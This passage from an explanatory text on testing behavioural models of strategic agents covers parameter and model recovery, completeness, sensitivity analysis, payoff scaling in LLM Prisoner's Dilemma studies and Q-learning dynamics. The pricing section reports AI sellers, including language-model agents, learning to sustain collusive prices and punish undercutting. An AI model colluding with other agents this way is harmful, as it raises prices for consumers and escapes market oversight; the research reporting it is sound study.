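The strategic prompt shifted every winner towards models that track the opponent. This is not very surprising, because the prompt tells the agent to predict the opponent. A win for influence play also doesn't show that an agent predicts well. With the strategic prompt, Gemini predicted the employer's move correctly significantly less often than a coin flip would.

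### Separate runs treated as one player

The other 1,700 agents and 184 people played rock-paper-scissors in 40-round blocks against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level. It did better against the more sophisticated programs than against the simpler ones, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse.

Sohail and colleagues compared value learning, fictitious play, two versions of EWA, CHASE and ToMk using random-effects model selection. CHASE won for people and for DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt, fictitious play for DeepSeek with the strategic prompt, and ToMk for GPT-5. Each winner had a protected exceedance probability of at least 0.99.

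For GPT-5, this near-certainty depends on the penalty for complexity, because CHASE and ToMk had statistically indistinguishable log-likelihoods but CHASE has more parameters. The researchers still used CHASE to interpret GPT-5's play, since it estimates the agent's beliefs in every round. By those estimates, GPT-5 adapted to all three programs, whereas people adapted clearly only to the simplest. But agents and people that adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher after correction for multiple tests.

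People played all three programs in sequence, but each language-model run played only one. To fit the same models, the researchers joined three runs into one artificial participant, which left 565 participants from 1,700 runs. They argue that this is justified because the fitted models carry no memory from one opponent to the next, and because shuffling the runs made no significant difference to the parameter estimates. These are good reasons to trust the fits, but we still can't tell how a single GPT-5 agent would react to a change of opponent, because no agent played more than one.

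### Can the analysis recover a known answer?

A model can also be misleading because the data can't determine its parameters. To check for this, the analyst uses parameter recovery, which means simulating play from the model with known parameter values, fitting the model to that play and comparing the estimates with the true values.

Wilson and Collins simulated a value learner choosing between two slot machines for 1,000 rounds and repeated this 1,000 times with different parameter values. Fitting the model to the simulated choices recovered the precision well when it was between 1 and 10, but less well outside that range, where estimates of the learning rate were also worse. Once precision is very high, raising it further hardly changes the choices. They advise simulating with parameter values in the range estimated from the real data.

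They also recommend checking whether the estimates are correlated with each other. In the penny game, for example, raising the share s of level-0 players can have the same effect as raising the share ε of random moves by level-1 players. At X = 9 the chance of Down is (s + ε − sε)/2, so if the true values are s = 0.4 and ε = 0, the fit could just as well return s = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

Analysts often summarise recovery by the correlation between true and estimated values. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* calls recovery poor when this correlation is below 0.5 and excellent when it is above 0.9. But the correlation depends on how much the simulated agents differ. If we fit noisy level 1 to 100 moves per agent and the true values of ε are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is about 0.96. With the same model and amount of data,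 it is about 0.24 if the agents are nearly identical, with true values averaging 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

Copies of one language model are close to the second case. In the inspection game, people with a higher fitted weight on influencing the employer switched more often and earned more. Within the groups of language-model agents, these relationships were weaker and only partly present. Sohail and colleagues conclude that only the human results can be interpreted as individual differences.

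Model recovery applies the same idea to the ranking. The analyst simulates play from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to every simulated dataset and counts how often the model that generated the data ranks first. The table gives approximate percentages for three models of the penny game, each with its parameter set to give 80% Up at X = 9. As in the earlier test, we fit to 100 moves at X = 9 and score on 100 moves at X = 4.

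| Model that generated the play | Noisy level 1 wins | QRE wins | Logit response to a coin-flipper wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy level 1 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| QRE | 7% | 45% | 48% |
| Logit response to a coin-flipper | 5% | 41% | 54% |

Each row gives the chance that each model wins when a particular model is true. An analyst with real data knows the winner and wants the chance that it is true, so *The value of confidence* reports both. If the three models are equally plausible beforehand, QRE generated the play in only 48% of the cases that it wins. But in 91% of them, the play came from either QRE or the other model in which Row responds to the size of the prize. A QRE win is therefore good evidence that the prize matters to Row, but no evidence that Row anticipates Column's response to it.

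Running this test before collecting data can reveal a bad design, such as one that uses only X = 9, where noisy level 1 and QRE always tie. The test should use the same number of moves, data split and score as the real comparison. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* simulated 200 participants per model with parameters drawn from a broad range. A broad range is sensible when nobody knows the true values. However, recovery can be good on average and still poor near the values that fit a particular agent, so the analyst should test those values separately.

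Wilson and Collins call successful parameter recovery a best case, because the fitted model generated the data. The same is true of model recovery. Even perfect model recovery would not have revealed that value learning failed for DeepSeek, because none of the simulated agents would have behaved like DeepSeek.

### How much is there to predict?

A low score can mean that a model is poor or that the agent is unpredictable. To separate the two, Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan define a theory's completeness in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019):

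completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a naive prediction such as uniform play, and the model uses its best-fitting parameters. A completeness of 0 means the model predicts no better than the baseline, and 1 means no other model could predict better with the same information.

For the two invented records, the error is the sum over the two games of (predicted − recorded frequency of Up)². Uniform play predicts 0.5 in both games, so its error is 0.3² + 0.16² = 0.1156. The lowest achievable error is zero. Equilibrium makes the same predictions as uniform play, so its completeness is 0%. Noisy level 1 does best by predicting 0.73 in both games, for an error of 0.0098 and a completeness of 92%. QRE's completeness is over 99%.

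Noisy level 1 has a completeness of 92%, even though it can't respond to the prize, because most of the achievable improvement comes from knowing that Row prefers Up. If the baseline is instead the best single frequency for both games, noisy level 1's completeness drops to 0 and QRE's to about 96%. This baseline is more useful for an analyst who wants to know whether the agent responds to the prize.

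Completeness also depends on which information the predictions may use. In the record with 12 switches, a constant 80% is the best possible prediction from the payoffs alone, so its completeness is 100%. If predictions may also use the previous move, the constant prediction's completeness falls to 59%, while the repetition model reaches 95%. The repetition model still plays Up only half the time when it generates its own moves, so high completeness can't replace a generative check.

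Using the best-fitting parameters also favours theories that rule out very little. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) therefore defines a "probabilistic" completeness for theories that come with a distribution over their predictions. If we treat every ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely in noisy level 1 and average the error over these values, the model's completeness against uniform play falls from 92% to 55%. As with the marginal likelihood, every parameter value that predicts badly lowers the theory's score.

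A model that can fit anything will have high completeness whatever the agent does. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), by Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, measures this flexibility by fitting the model to randomly generated data. A model's restrictiveness is its average error after fitting, as a fraction of the baseline's error. It is 1 for a model that never improves on the baseline and 0 for one that fits everything.

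Suppose the random data are pairs of Up frequencies, one for each prize, with every pair equally likely. Equilibrium has a restrictiveness of 1. A model with a separate free frequency for each game has a restrictiveness of 0, so its perfect completeness on the real data doesn't count in its favour. Noisy level 1 has a restrictiveness of 0.75. QRE fits the invented records better than noisy level 1 and is not much more flexible, since its restrictiveness is close to 0.75.

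*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) compares restrictiveness with an older measure by the economist Reinhard Selten, based on the fraction of possible datasets that a model fits perfectly. In the penny game, Selten's measure gives all one-parameter models the same score, because each fits only a curve within the square of possible pairs, and a curve has no area. A model whose curve wound through the whole square would come close to fitting any data, yet it would get the same score as noisy level 1. Its restrictiveness would be near 0, even though it has only one parameter.

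Restrictiveness has a weakness too, because the random data come from a set that someone has to define in advance, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) notes. If we admit only pairs in which Row plays Up at least half the time at both prizes, the restrictiveness of noisy level 1 drops from 0.75 to 0.125. Both numbers are correct, but to get the second we have to assume that Row leans towards Up, which is most of what noisy level 1 predicts.

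## Testing whether the ranking depends on assumptions

Several results in the penny game have depended on the analyst's choices. Limiting noisy level 1's share of random moves to 10% cut its Bayes factor over equilibrium from 47 million to 12. Dividing the record by moves instead of by games cut QRE's lead over noisy level 1 from 9.6 to 2.4. Someone who sees only one of these numbers can't tell how much of it comes from the analyst's choice rather than the agent's play.

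Sensitivity analysis can show whether the ranking depends on the analyst's assumptions. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes it as dividing the uncertainty in a model's output among the inputs that cause it, and distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the output is. When we compare behavioural models, the output is a result such as QRE's lead, and the inputs are the analyst's assumptions. Uncertainty analysis gives the range of leads that reasonable assumptions produce, and sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions cause that range.

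### What to change

| Group | Examples | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis | Prior, scoring rule, split, level-0 rule, assumed beliefs about the opponent | Refitting the models to the same record |
| The data | Leaving out one game, opponent or agent at a time | Refitting the models to a smaller record |
| The agent's circumstances | Prompt, language, temperature, size of the payoffs | Collecting new play |

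The procedure is the same for all three groups:

1. State the conclusion to be tested and the baseline analysis that produced it.
2. List the alternatives to each choice before trying any of them. An alternative belongs on the list if the analyst would have accepted it as the baseline.
3. Rerun the whole comparison under each alternative, including the fitting.
4. Record the lead and its standard error each time. A change of winner means little if the lead was small both times.
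5. If the conclusion reverses, look for the games or moves responsible.

The second step guards against narrowing an input's range until the results look more comfortable, a temptation Saltelli and colleagues describe. For some choices, the alternatives are easy to list. For example, d'Eon and colleagues found little agreement among researchers on how to score behavioural models, so an analyst can try the common scores.

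Testing only small changes to an assumption can miss a threshold where the predictions change. Noisy level 1 assumes a level-0 Column that plays Left half the time, but it makes the same predictions for any level-0 Column that plays Left more than 20% of the time, because Up is then the best reply at both prizes. If level 0 plays Left only 15% of the time, Up is still the best reply at X = 9, but Down becomes the best reply at X = 4. With ε still at 0.4, noisy level 1 then predicts 20% Up at X = 4, and its score falls from −69.4 to −113.8.

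### Changing several assumptions together

Most analysts keep a baseline and change one assumption at a time. Suppose that in the baseline, QRE leads noisy level 1 by 5.2 when both models are fitted at X = 9 and tested at X = 4. QRE assumes that Row correctly anticipates Column's noisy play, but Row could instead expect Column to choose by coin flip. The baseline also applies the same λ to the points in both games, but we could first divide each game's payoffs by the largest one, so that λ measures sensitivity to payoffs relative to that maximum. The table gives the lead over noisy level 1 for all four combinations.

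| What Row expects from Column | λ applied to points | λ applied to rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Column's actual noisy play (QRE) | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Coin-flipping | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Changing only the beliefs lowers the lead by 0.1, and changing only the units lowers it by 0.6. Changing both lowers it by 2.6, far more than 0.7, the sum of the separate effects. The two changes therefore interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, and changing one assumption at a time can't reveal this. Against a coin-flipper, Up's advantage over Down is 44% of the top prize at X = 9 and 38% at X = 4, so a λ applied to rescaled payoffs predicts 76% Up at X = 4, close to noisy level 1's 80%. In QRE, Column's response to Row playing Up keeps the prediction down to 72%.

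Saltelli and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. If each assumption is one dimension of a cube with the baseline at its centre, changing one assumption at a time never reaches the corners, where several assumptions change together. All the points it reaches lie within the sphere that touches the cube's faces. This sphere fills about half of a three-dimensional cube but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one. They think researchers still use this method partly because a single change is easy to interpret, since any difference in the result must come from it.

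A factorial design runs the analysis under every combination of assumptions. Six assumptions with three options each require 729 analyses, compared with 13 when changing one assumption at a time. Running them all is quick for models as simple as these. For slower models, the analyst can run a random sample of the combinations.

A variance-based index then summarises how much each assumption matters. The first-order index is

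Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

where y is the result, such as the lead, and xᵢ is one assumption. For each option of xᵢ, the analyst averages y over all combinations of the other assumptions. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of y over all combinations. It equals the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst could settle that assumption.

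In the example, the average lead is 4.90 with QRE's beliefs and 3.88 with coin-flipping beliefs. Dividing the variance of these two averages (0.26) by the variance of the four leads (1.07) gives an index of 0.24 for beliefs. The same calculation gives 0.56 for the units. The remaining 0.20 is due to the interaction between beliefs and units. An assumption's total-effect index also includes its interactions, so it is 0.44 for beliefs and 0.76 for units.

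The indices also depend on which alternatives the analyst lists. Suppose we add a third option for Row's belief, that Column plays the equilibrium mix. Row's moves then have equal expected payoffs, so a logit response predicts 50% Up for every λ, and the lead over noisy level 1 is only 0.1 in either unit. Adding this option raises the index for beliefs from 0.24 to 0.89 and lowers the index for units to 0.06.

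### Two values of λ that fit equally well

At X = 9, Row has an 80% chance of playing Up both when λ = 0.409 and when λ = 2.925, because the chance rises with λ to a peak of almost 90% at about λ = 1.15 and then falls.

| λ | Up, X = 9 | Left, X = 9 | Up, X = 4 | Row's log-likelihood at X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.409 | 0.800 | 0.439 | 0.636 | −64.2 |
| 2.925 | 0.800 | 0.147 | 0.685 | −64.2 |

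Row's gain from playing Up instead of Down is 10q − 1, where q is the probability of Left. That gain is 3.39 points at the smaller λ and 0.474 at the larger one. The larger λ is about seven times the smaller, but the gain it multiplies is about a seventh as large, so both values of λ give the same odds of 4 to 1 in favour of Up.

The choice between the two values hardly affects the accuracy of the forecast for Row at X = 4, since the predictions of 64% and 69% lie on either side of the recorded 66%. The choice of λ also makes little difference to the score when we fit QRE at X = 4 and forecast X = 9. The fitted λ can be 0.512 or 3.668, which give predictions of 83% and 76% Up and scores of −50.4 and −50.5.

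The interpretation changes much more, because researchers often read λ as a measure of how rational a player is, and Row would be seven times as rational under one fit as under the other. A fitting program that starts near zero and climbs to the nearest peak will return 0.409 without any warning. To find the other value, the analyst has to start from several points or plot the likelihood over a wide range of λ.

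Row's moves at X = 9 can't distinguish the two values of λ, but Column's moves can do so quickly. Suppose Column played Left 42 times in 100, another invented count. The log-likelihood of Column's record is −68.1 with λ = 0.409 and −89.7 with λ = 2.925, a difference of about 22 in favour of the smaller value. At that rate, about 14 of Column's moves would give a difference of 3.

This assumes that both players share one λ. If each has its own, their frequencies at X = 9 give λ = 0.43 for Row and 0.54 for Column, so the evidence for low precision doesn't depend on that assumption.

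### Leaving out games, opponents or agents

One game or agent can decide a comparison. In the earlier example with ten agents, one agent reversed the total Bayes factor of the other nine. To check for this, the analyst leaves out each game, opponent or agent in turn, refits the models and ranks them again. In the penny game, leaving out the data for either prize makes QRE and noisy level 1 tie, because each can match the recorded share of Ups in the remaining game. The evidence for QRE therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two games.

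With more data, the analyst can also leave out whole types of games. Wright and Leyton-Brown sorted their 142 games by the number and type of their equilibria, and by how far one can solve them by removing moves that are always worse than another. Their main result, that quantal level-k predicted people best, was essentially the same in each group. They also found practically no relationship between how well a model did on a study's data and whether that study had considered the model.

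The fitted parameters were less stable than the ranking. Wright and Leyton-Brown usually got different values from those in the papers that introduced the models, partly because each of their training sets contained only some of the games. A claim like "these players reason 1.5 steps ahead on average" therefore needs this check at least as much as a claim about which model predicts best.

### Changing a language model's settings

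The third group of changes requires new play, and Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a single-author working draft from June, shows what a factorial design can do there. He used Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight language models, and varied five settings:

- model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in six steps
- temperature, from 0.2 to 1.3 in five steps
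- quantisation, which means storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory, here in 4 or 8 bits
- tuning, either the base model, which only continues text, or a version trained to follow instructions
- framing, with a neutral, cooperative or competitive prompt.

This gives 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 360 combinations. The agents played a public goods game and the guessing game in which the target is two thirds of the average guess. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a selfish player keeps all their tokens.

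Teo regressed several measures of play in the public goods game on all five settings. Of these, tuning had the largest effect on first-round contributions, with the instruction-tuned models giving more. Because the design is balanced, the squared coefficients approximate each setting's share of the variance. Tuning accounts for nearly half of the variance in first-round contributions and temperature for about 1%. For the change in contributions over the ten rounds, tuning accounts for about 19% and temperature for about 18%. Which settings matter therefore depends on the behaviour being predicted. Some of the tuning effect may also come from wording, because the base models received a prompt that ended mid-sentence, while the others received an instruction.

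Framing had no significant effect on first-round contributions overall, but its effect depended on model size. Smaller models contributed more with the competitive prompt than with the cooperative one, while larger models contributed less. An experiment with only one model size could therefore have found an effect in either direction.

Quantisation had no significant average effect on any measure in the public goods game. But in the guessing game, the 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.91 with 4-bit weights, 44.5 with 8-bit weights and 39.2 with 16-bit weights. If level 0 guesses 50 and each higher level guesses two thirds of the guess one level below, a guess of 0.91 corresponds to about ten steps of reasoning and 44.5 to less than one. Teo treats the low guess as an artefact of quantisation.

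The level-0 rule matters just as much. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. This guess is less than one step from a level-0 guess of 50 but exactly two steps from a level-0 guess of 100, because it is two thirds of two thirds of 100.

In the guessing game, guesses fall steadily with model size only if one leaves out two of the six sizes, 3 and 32 billion parameters. This weakens one of the draft's main conclusions, that larger models reason more deeply. The reported p-value of 0.042 is the chance that four values in random order would each be lower than the one before.

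The public goods game gives more consistent results. Teo told agents what the others would contribute and measured how much the agents' own contributions rose. For each extra token from the others, agents contributed 0.12 to 0.23 more tokens with a small model, 0.25 to 0.34 more with a medium one and 0.47 to 0.70 more with the largest, and size had the same effect at every temperature. However, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, regardless of what the others do, so a stronger response may show reciprocity rather than deeper reasoning.

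### Multiplying the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by a positive number α doesn't change its Nash equilibria, because a player's best reply depends only on which move has the highest expected payoff. Logit choice probabilities depend on λ times the difference in expected payoff between moves. Multiplying the payoffs by α also multiplies this difference by α, so the probabilities change unless one divides λ by α.

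Suppose we multiply every payoff in the penny game at X = 9 by ten. Equilibrium still predicts 50% Up, and QRE still predicts 80% if λ falls from 0.409 to 0.0409. If λ stays at 0.409, QRE predicts 74%, because the change is equivalent to raising λ to 4.09 in the original game, well past the value at which the predicted share of Up peaks. For a Row that expects Column to choose each action half the time, the odds of Up rise from 4 to 1 to about a million to 1.

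Wright and Leyton-Brown write that a λ suited to payoffs in cents becomes λ/100 for payoffs in dollars, but it should become 100λ.

Experimenters can also address the problem when they design the experiment. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) uses several families of games in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or continue. The researchers rescaled the payoffs to make expected earnings similar across the families, partly so that the estimates of λ would be comparable.

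Rescaling only one player's payoffs also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but adjusting a shared λ can't undo its effect on QRE. If we double only Column's payoffs at X = 9 and keep λ = 0.409, the chance of Up drops from 80% to 77%. Raising λ to 0.637 restores the 80%, but the chance of Left is then 32% instead of 44%. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) makes a related point about a model that determines the precision itself instead of fitting it. Rescaling everyone's payoffs doesn't change that model's predictions, because the precision adjusts, but rescaling one player's payoffs can.

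Wright and Leyton-Brown see a theoretical problem in how QRE's predictions depend on the scale of utilities, because multiplying a utility function by a constant isn't supposed to change what it represents. But they add that the dependence makes sense if people play differently for larger stakes. An experiment is needed to determine whether a learned agent plays differently when the stakes are larger.

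### Payoff size and language in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran this experiment with five commercial language models. Each model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against itself, with payoffs stated as penalties to minimise. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They tested every factor in five languages and with all four pairings of agents told "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 matches. The study cost less than $160, including a sixth model and failed runs.

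| Model | Cooperation at ×0.01 | At ×1 | At ×1,000 | Range over all ten factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.081 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.095 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.636 |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five at the smallest payoffs and the most cooperative at the largest, although the game was strategically the same.

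The range, meaning the highest rate minus the lowest, is always positive even if payoff size has no effect, so it can't show sensitivity to payoff size without a test. Han and colleagues shuffled the payoff labels among matches 2,000 times and recalculated the range each time. For Claude, the shuffled data rarely produced a range as large as the real one (p = 0.0025). For the other four models, no shuffle did.

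Neither simple way of handling λ predicts these results. Dividing λ by the factor that multiplies the payoffs leaves predicted cooperation unchanged. Keeping λ fixed implies that a selfish logit player that considers only the current round will cooperate at a rate that falls towards zero as the payoffs grow, but GPT and Grok cooperated more. A behavioural model fitted at one payoff size can therefore fail badly at another. With English prompts, Grok cooperated 88% of the time at the original payoffs and 14% of the time at payoffs a hundredth of the size. A model that predicted 88% cooperation at the smaller payoffs would have a mean log score of −1.84 per move, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip.

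The language model's identity accounts for 45% of the variance in average cooperation rates, payoff size for 6% and language for 1.5%. These first-order indices understate the effect of payoff size because they exclude interactions. Its interaction with the model adds 18% and its interaction with language nearly 4%, for a total of 27%. Summing the effects of payoff size across models hides them because the models often respond in opposite directions.

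When the researchers left out Grok, the main effect of payoff size dropped to 0.9% and was no longer significant, although each of the other four models still responded to payoff size. A simpler test of whether cooperation varies with payoff size across all matches remained significant whichever model they left out. The conclusion that payoff size matters therefore doesn't depend on any one model, but the conclusion that it has a common effect on all models depends on including Grok.

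Payoff size also changed the effect of the instructions. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, GPT showed no clear difference, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. The researchers suggest that the prompt's criminal interrogation story may leave it unclear whether to cooperate with the partner or the authorities.

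The Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward, so differences between languages may come from this wording rather than from the languages themselves. Comparing payoff sizes within one language avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the agents responded to the size of the stakes or to how the numbers were written, since small payoffs appeared as decimals such as 0.06.

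### Reporting what held and what reversed

For each conclusion, the analyst should report the changes under which it held and those under which it reversed or became too close to call. For the penny game, the report could look like this:

| Conclusion | Held | Reversed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A model that responds to the prize predicts Row better than noisy level 1 | With both values of λ, both scores (log-likelihood and squared error), both payoff units, and either game as the test | Practically tied if Row expects equilibrium play; no test possible with only one game |
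| QRE predicts Row better than a logit response to a coin-flipper | QRE ahead in all these comparisons | Lead at X = 4 within two standard errors in either payoff unit |
| Row's precision is low | With Column's moves included, whether or not the players share λ | Two values, seven times apart, fit equally well without Column's moves |

If a conclusion reverses under a reasonable alternative assumption, the analyst should state the conclusion together with the assumption it needs. Here, the analyst could say that Row responds to the prize, assuming Row expects Column to play Left fairly often. The analyst could test that assumption, for example by asking the agent to predict Column's next move.

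Even a conclusion that holds throughout is limited to the changes the analyst tried. People in public goods games usually contribute less as the rounds go by, and in the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, temperature, precision, tuning and framing. The steepest decline was 0.63 tokens per round, and in most combinations contributions stayed level or rose. However, all the models he tested came from one family.

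## Predicting reinforcement-learned agents

An analyst studying a reinforcement-learned agent often has the training program and can run it again, whereas an analyst studying people can't see the process that produced their habits. The agent's learning rule can therefore serve as a candidate model, and it may have no parameters to fit because the program's settings are already known.

| Target | How the training program helps | Held-out data |
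|---|---|---|
| Play during training | Feed the recorded moves and payoffs into the learning rule, which returns a probability for each next move | Later rounds, or other training runs |
| One finished policy | Little, since the analyst can sample the policy or read out its probabilities | New matches, opponents or games |
| The spread of finished policies | Run the training with many seeds and count what each run learned | New seeds, or seeds from a new game |

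A rerun is informative only if it copies the whole set-up, including the agents' initial values. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, a 2026 paper, trained pairs of agents 1,000 times in a game where cooperating is the better move. When the agents began by exploring at random, they almost always learned to cooperate unconditionally. When they began with only 2% exploration, the strategy they learned depended on their initial values.

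### From Q-learning to quantal response

Q-learning, the algorithm used in most of this research, keeps an estimated value Q for each move. When the agent has no memory of earlier rounds, Q-learning is the same as the value learning described above, with learning rate α. Under softmax exploration, the agent chooses moves by the logit formula with temperature T = 1/λ.

In *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) work out which strategies two such learners end up playing. Their argument for Row in the penny game is as follows.

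1. By the logit formula, the log-odds of Up are L = ln(p/(1 − p)) = (Q(Up) − Q(Down))/T.
2. If the updates are small and frequent, each value drifts towards its move's current average payoff r, so dQ/dt = α(r − Q).
3. Subtracting the equation for Down from the one for Up and dividing by T gives dL/dt = α[(r(Up) − r(Down))/T − L].
4. L stops changing when it equals (r(Up) − r(Down))/T, which means p = σ(((X + 1)q − 1)/T).

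The last line is Row's QRE equation with λ = 1/T. Column's equation follows the same way, so the learners' strategies can stop changing only at a logit QRE. If the learners have different temperatures, each has its own λ, as in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023).

The result depends on several conditions:

- The agent attaches values to moves alone, not to moves in particular situations.
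- The learning rate is small enough for chance differences in payoffs to average out.
- The agent updates every move's value equally often. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the move just played. This leaves the resting points unchanged but can upset the approach to them, unless one divides each update by how often the agent plays that move.
- The temperature is positive and constant.
- The agent explores by softmax. The common alternative, ε-greedy exploration, picks the highest-valued move except for a share ε of random moves, however costly those are.

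When the conditions hold, λ is no longer a free parameter. Two learners with T = 2.44 have λ = 0.409, so QRE predicts 80% Up at X = 9 and 64% at X = 4 before anyone has recorded a move. If the programmer multiplies the payoffs but leaves T alone, λ stays the same and the predicted play changes.

Kianercy and Galstyan show that with two players, two moves each and any positive temperature, the small-step dynamics always converge to a rest point. The penny game has only one such point. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves convergence to a unique QRE in competitive games with more players, as long as every agent explores.

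Other games have several resting points. Suppose two players each earn 1 point for choosing the same option and nothing otherwise. Above T = 0.5, both end up choosing at random. At T = 0.4, they settle on one option or the other and choose it about 86% of the time. Choosing at random is still a QRE, but any small imbalance pushes the players away from it. Following the QRE branch from uniform play, as is usual, would therefore predict 50% for every run, which matches the average over many seeds but not the result of any single run.

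### When learning does not settle

At low temperatures, play can take a long time to settle. In the penny game with X = 9 and λ = 100, it spirals in towards the QRE, but near the QRE each loop is only about 9% smaller than the last. Kianercy and Galstyan think some earlier researchers mistook such slow convergence for permanent cycling.

Without the exploration term, play in the penny game circles the equilibrium forever. Row's log-odds return to the same value after each loop, so Row's gain from Up over Down must average zero over the loop. At X = 9, Column therefore plays Left 10% of the time on average, as in equilibrium.

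Large learning steps can also keep the players from settling. If both players update the values of both moves together at λ = 10 and X = 9, the resting point is stable only for learning rates below about 0.044. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that learning can be chaotic in games this small if players switch moves quickly enough.

In games with three moves, learners can keep cycling even when they learn in small steps. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a three-by-three game in which fictitious play never reaches the only equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows how to identify and compute stable cycles like this, which an analyst could use instead of a resting point to forecast play. Chaos is harder to forecast. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) recounts a study of rock-paper-scissors by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer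 in which chaotic and regular paths lie so close together that one can't tell in advance which kind will follow from a given starting point. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) finds that cycles and chaos are possible beyond Q-learning, in gradient-based learners, the family that includes most deep reinforcement learning.

No resting-point model can predict round-by-round play in these cases, however well its λ is fitted. An analyst can check for this problem by rerunning the training from slightly different starting values. If the runs diverge quickly, only short-term play and long-run frequencies are worth predicting.

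*Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (2026) tests forecasts of learning on payoffs held out from fitting. It covers simulated populations that follow known learning equations, so it has no individual agents' moves to predict. One of its methods, SINDy, fits equations to recorded paths. In one three-move test that pooled familiar and new payoffs, SINDy's error was 0.02 when predicting one step ahead and 0.20 when generating the whole path.

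### Q-learning in pricing games

The best-known results for reinforcement learners come from simulated markets. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that Q-learning sellers often learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one seller undercut the other, prices dropped and then gradually recovered, as they would if the sellers were punishing the deviation. The QRE result does not cover these sellers, because they remember the last round's prices and explore ε-greedily at a rate that falls towards zero.

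Calvano and colleagues described what their algorithms had learned, and did not test a fitted model on new markets. Researchers have since proposed several explanations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) lists too little exploration, sellers falling into step with each other, and the choice of initial values. These explanations predict different things when someone changes the algorithm, and much of the later work consists of such changes:

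- *Which values the seller updates.* John Asker and colleagues found high prices when sellers updated only the price they had charged. When sellers also updated the prices they had not charged, prices quickly fell to the one-shot equilibrium.
- *Exploration.* *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), an overview, cites work in which enough ε-greedy exploration removed collusion altogether.
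- *The market.* The same overview cites a study in which collusion broke down once the sellers' policies moved from the training environment to the market.
- *The partner.* In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model sellers reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average. When a Q-learner replaced one of them, sustained collusion did not emerge. Each condition had only ten runs.

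A model fitted to one set of sellers can therefore fail when any of these features changes, even if the payoffs are the same.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) comes closer to a forecast. It calculates the competitive and fully collusive prices from theory and predicts that the learned price will lie between them. When sellers also bid for advertising, the collusive price can be above or below the competitive price, depending on a market parameter, and the learned price should fall on the same side. The paper's simulations compare learned prices with both benchmarks across values of this parameter. A range is a weaker prediction than a probability for each price, but this range was not fitted to the learned prices.

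### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In a game with only two possible moves, researchers can identify the whole strategy an agent has learned. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in 12 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 25 if both defected and R (32, 40 or 48) if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. The discount factor δ, the weight on the next round's payoff relative to the current one, ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. For people, δ was the probability that the match continued.

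The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of agents for each version. Training normally ended once neither agent's policy had changed for 100 million rounds, and the pair then played 1,000 more rounds with their final policies. The human data came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants. The table gives cooperation rates in four of the versions. "More exploration" means that agents would try each move in each situation about 1,000 times during training through random exploration alone, instead of 20.

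| δ | R | People | Q-learners | Q-learners, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 48 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

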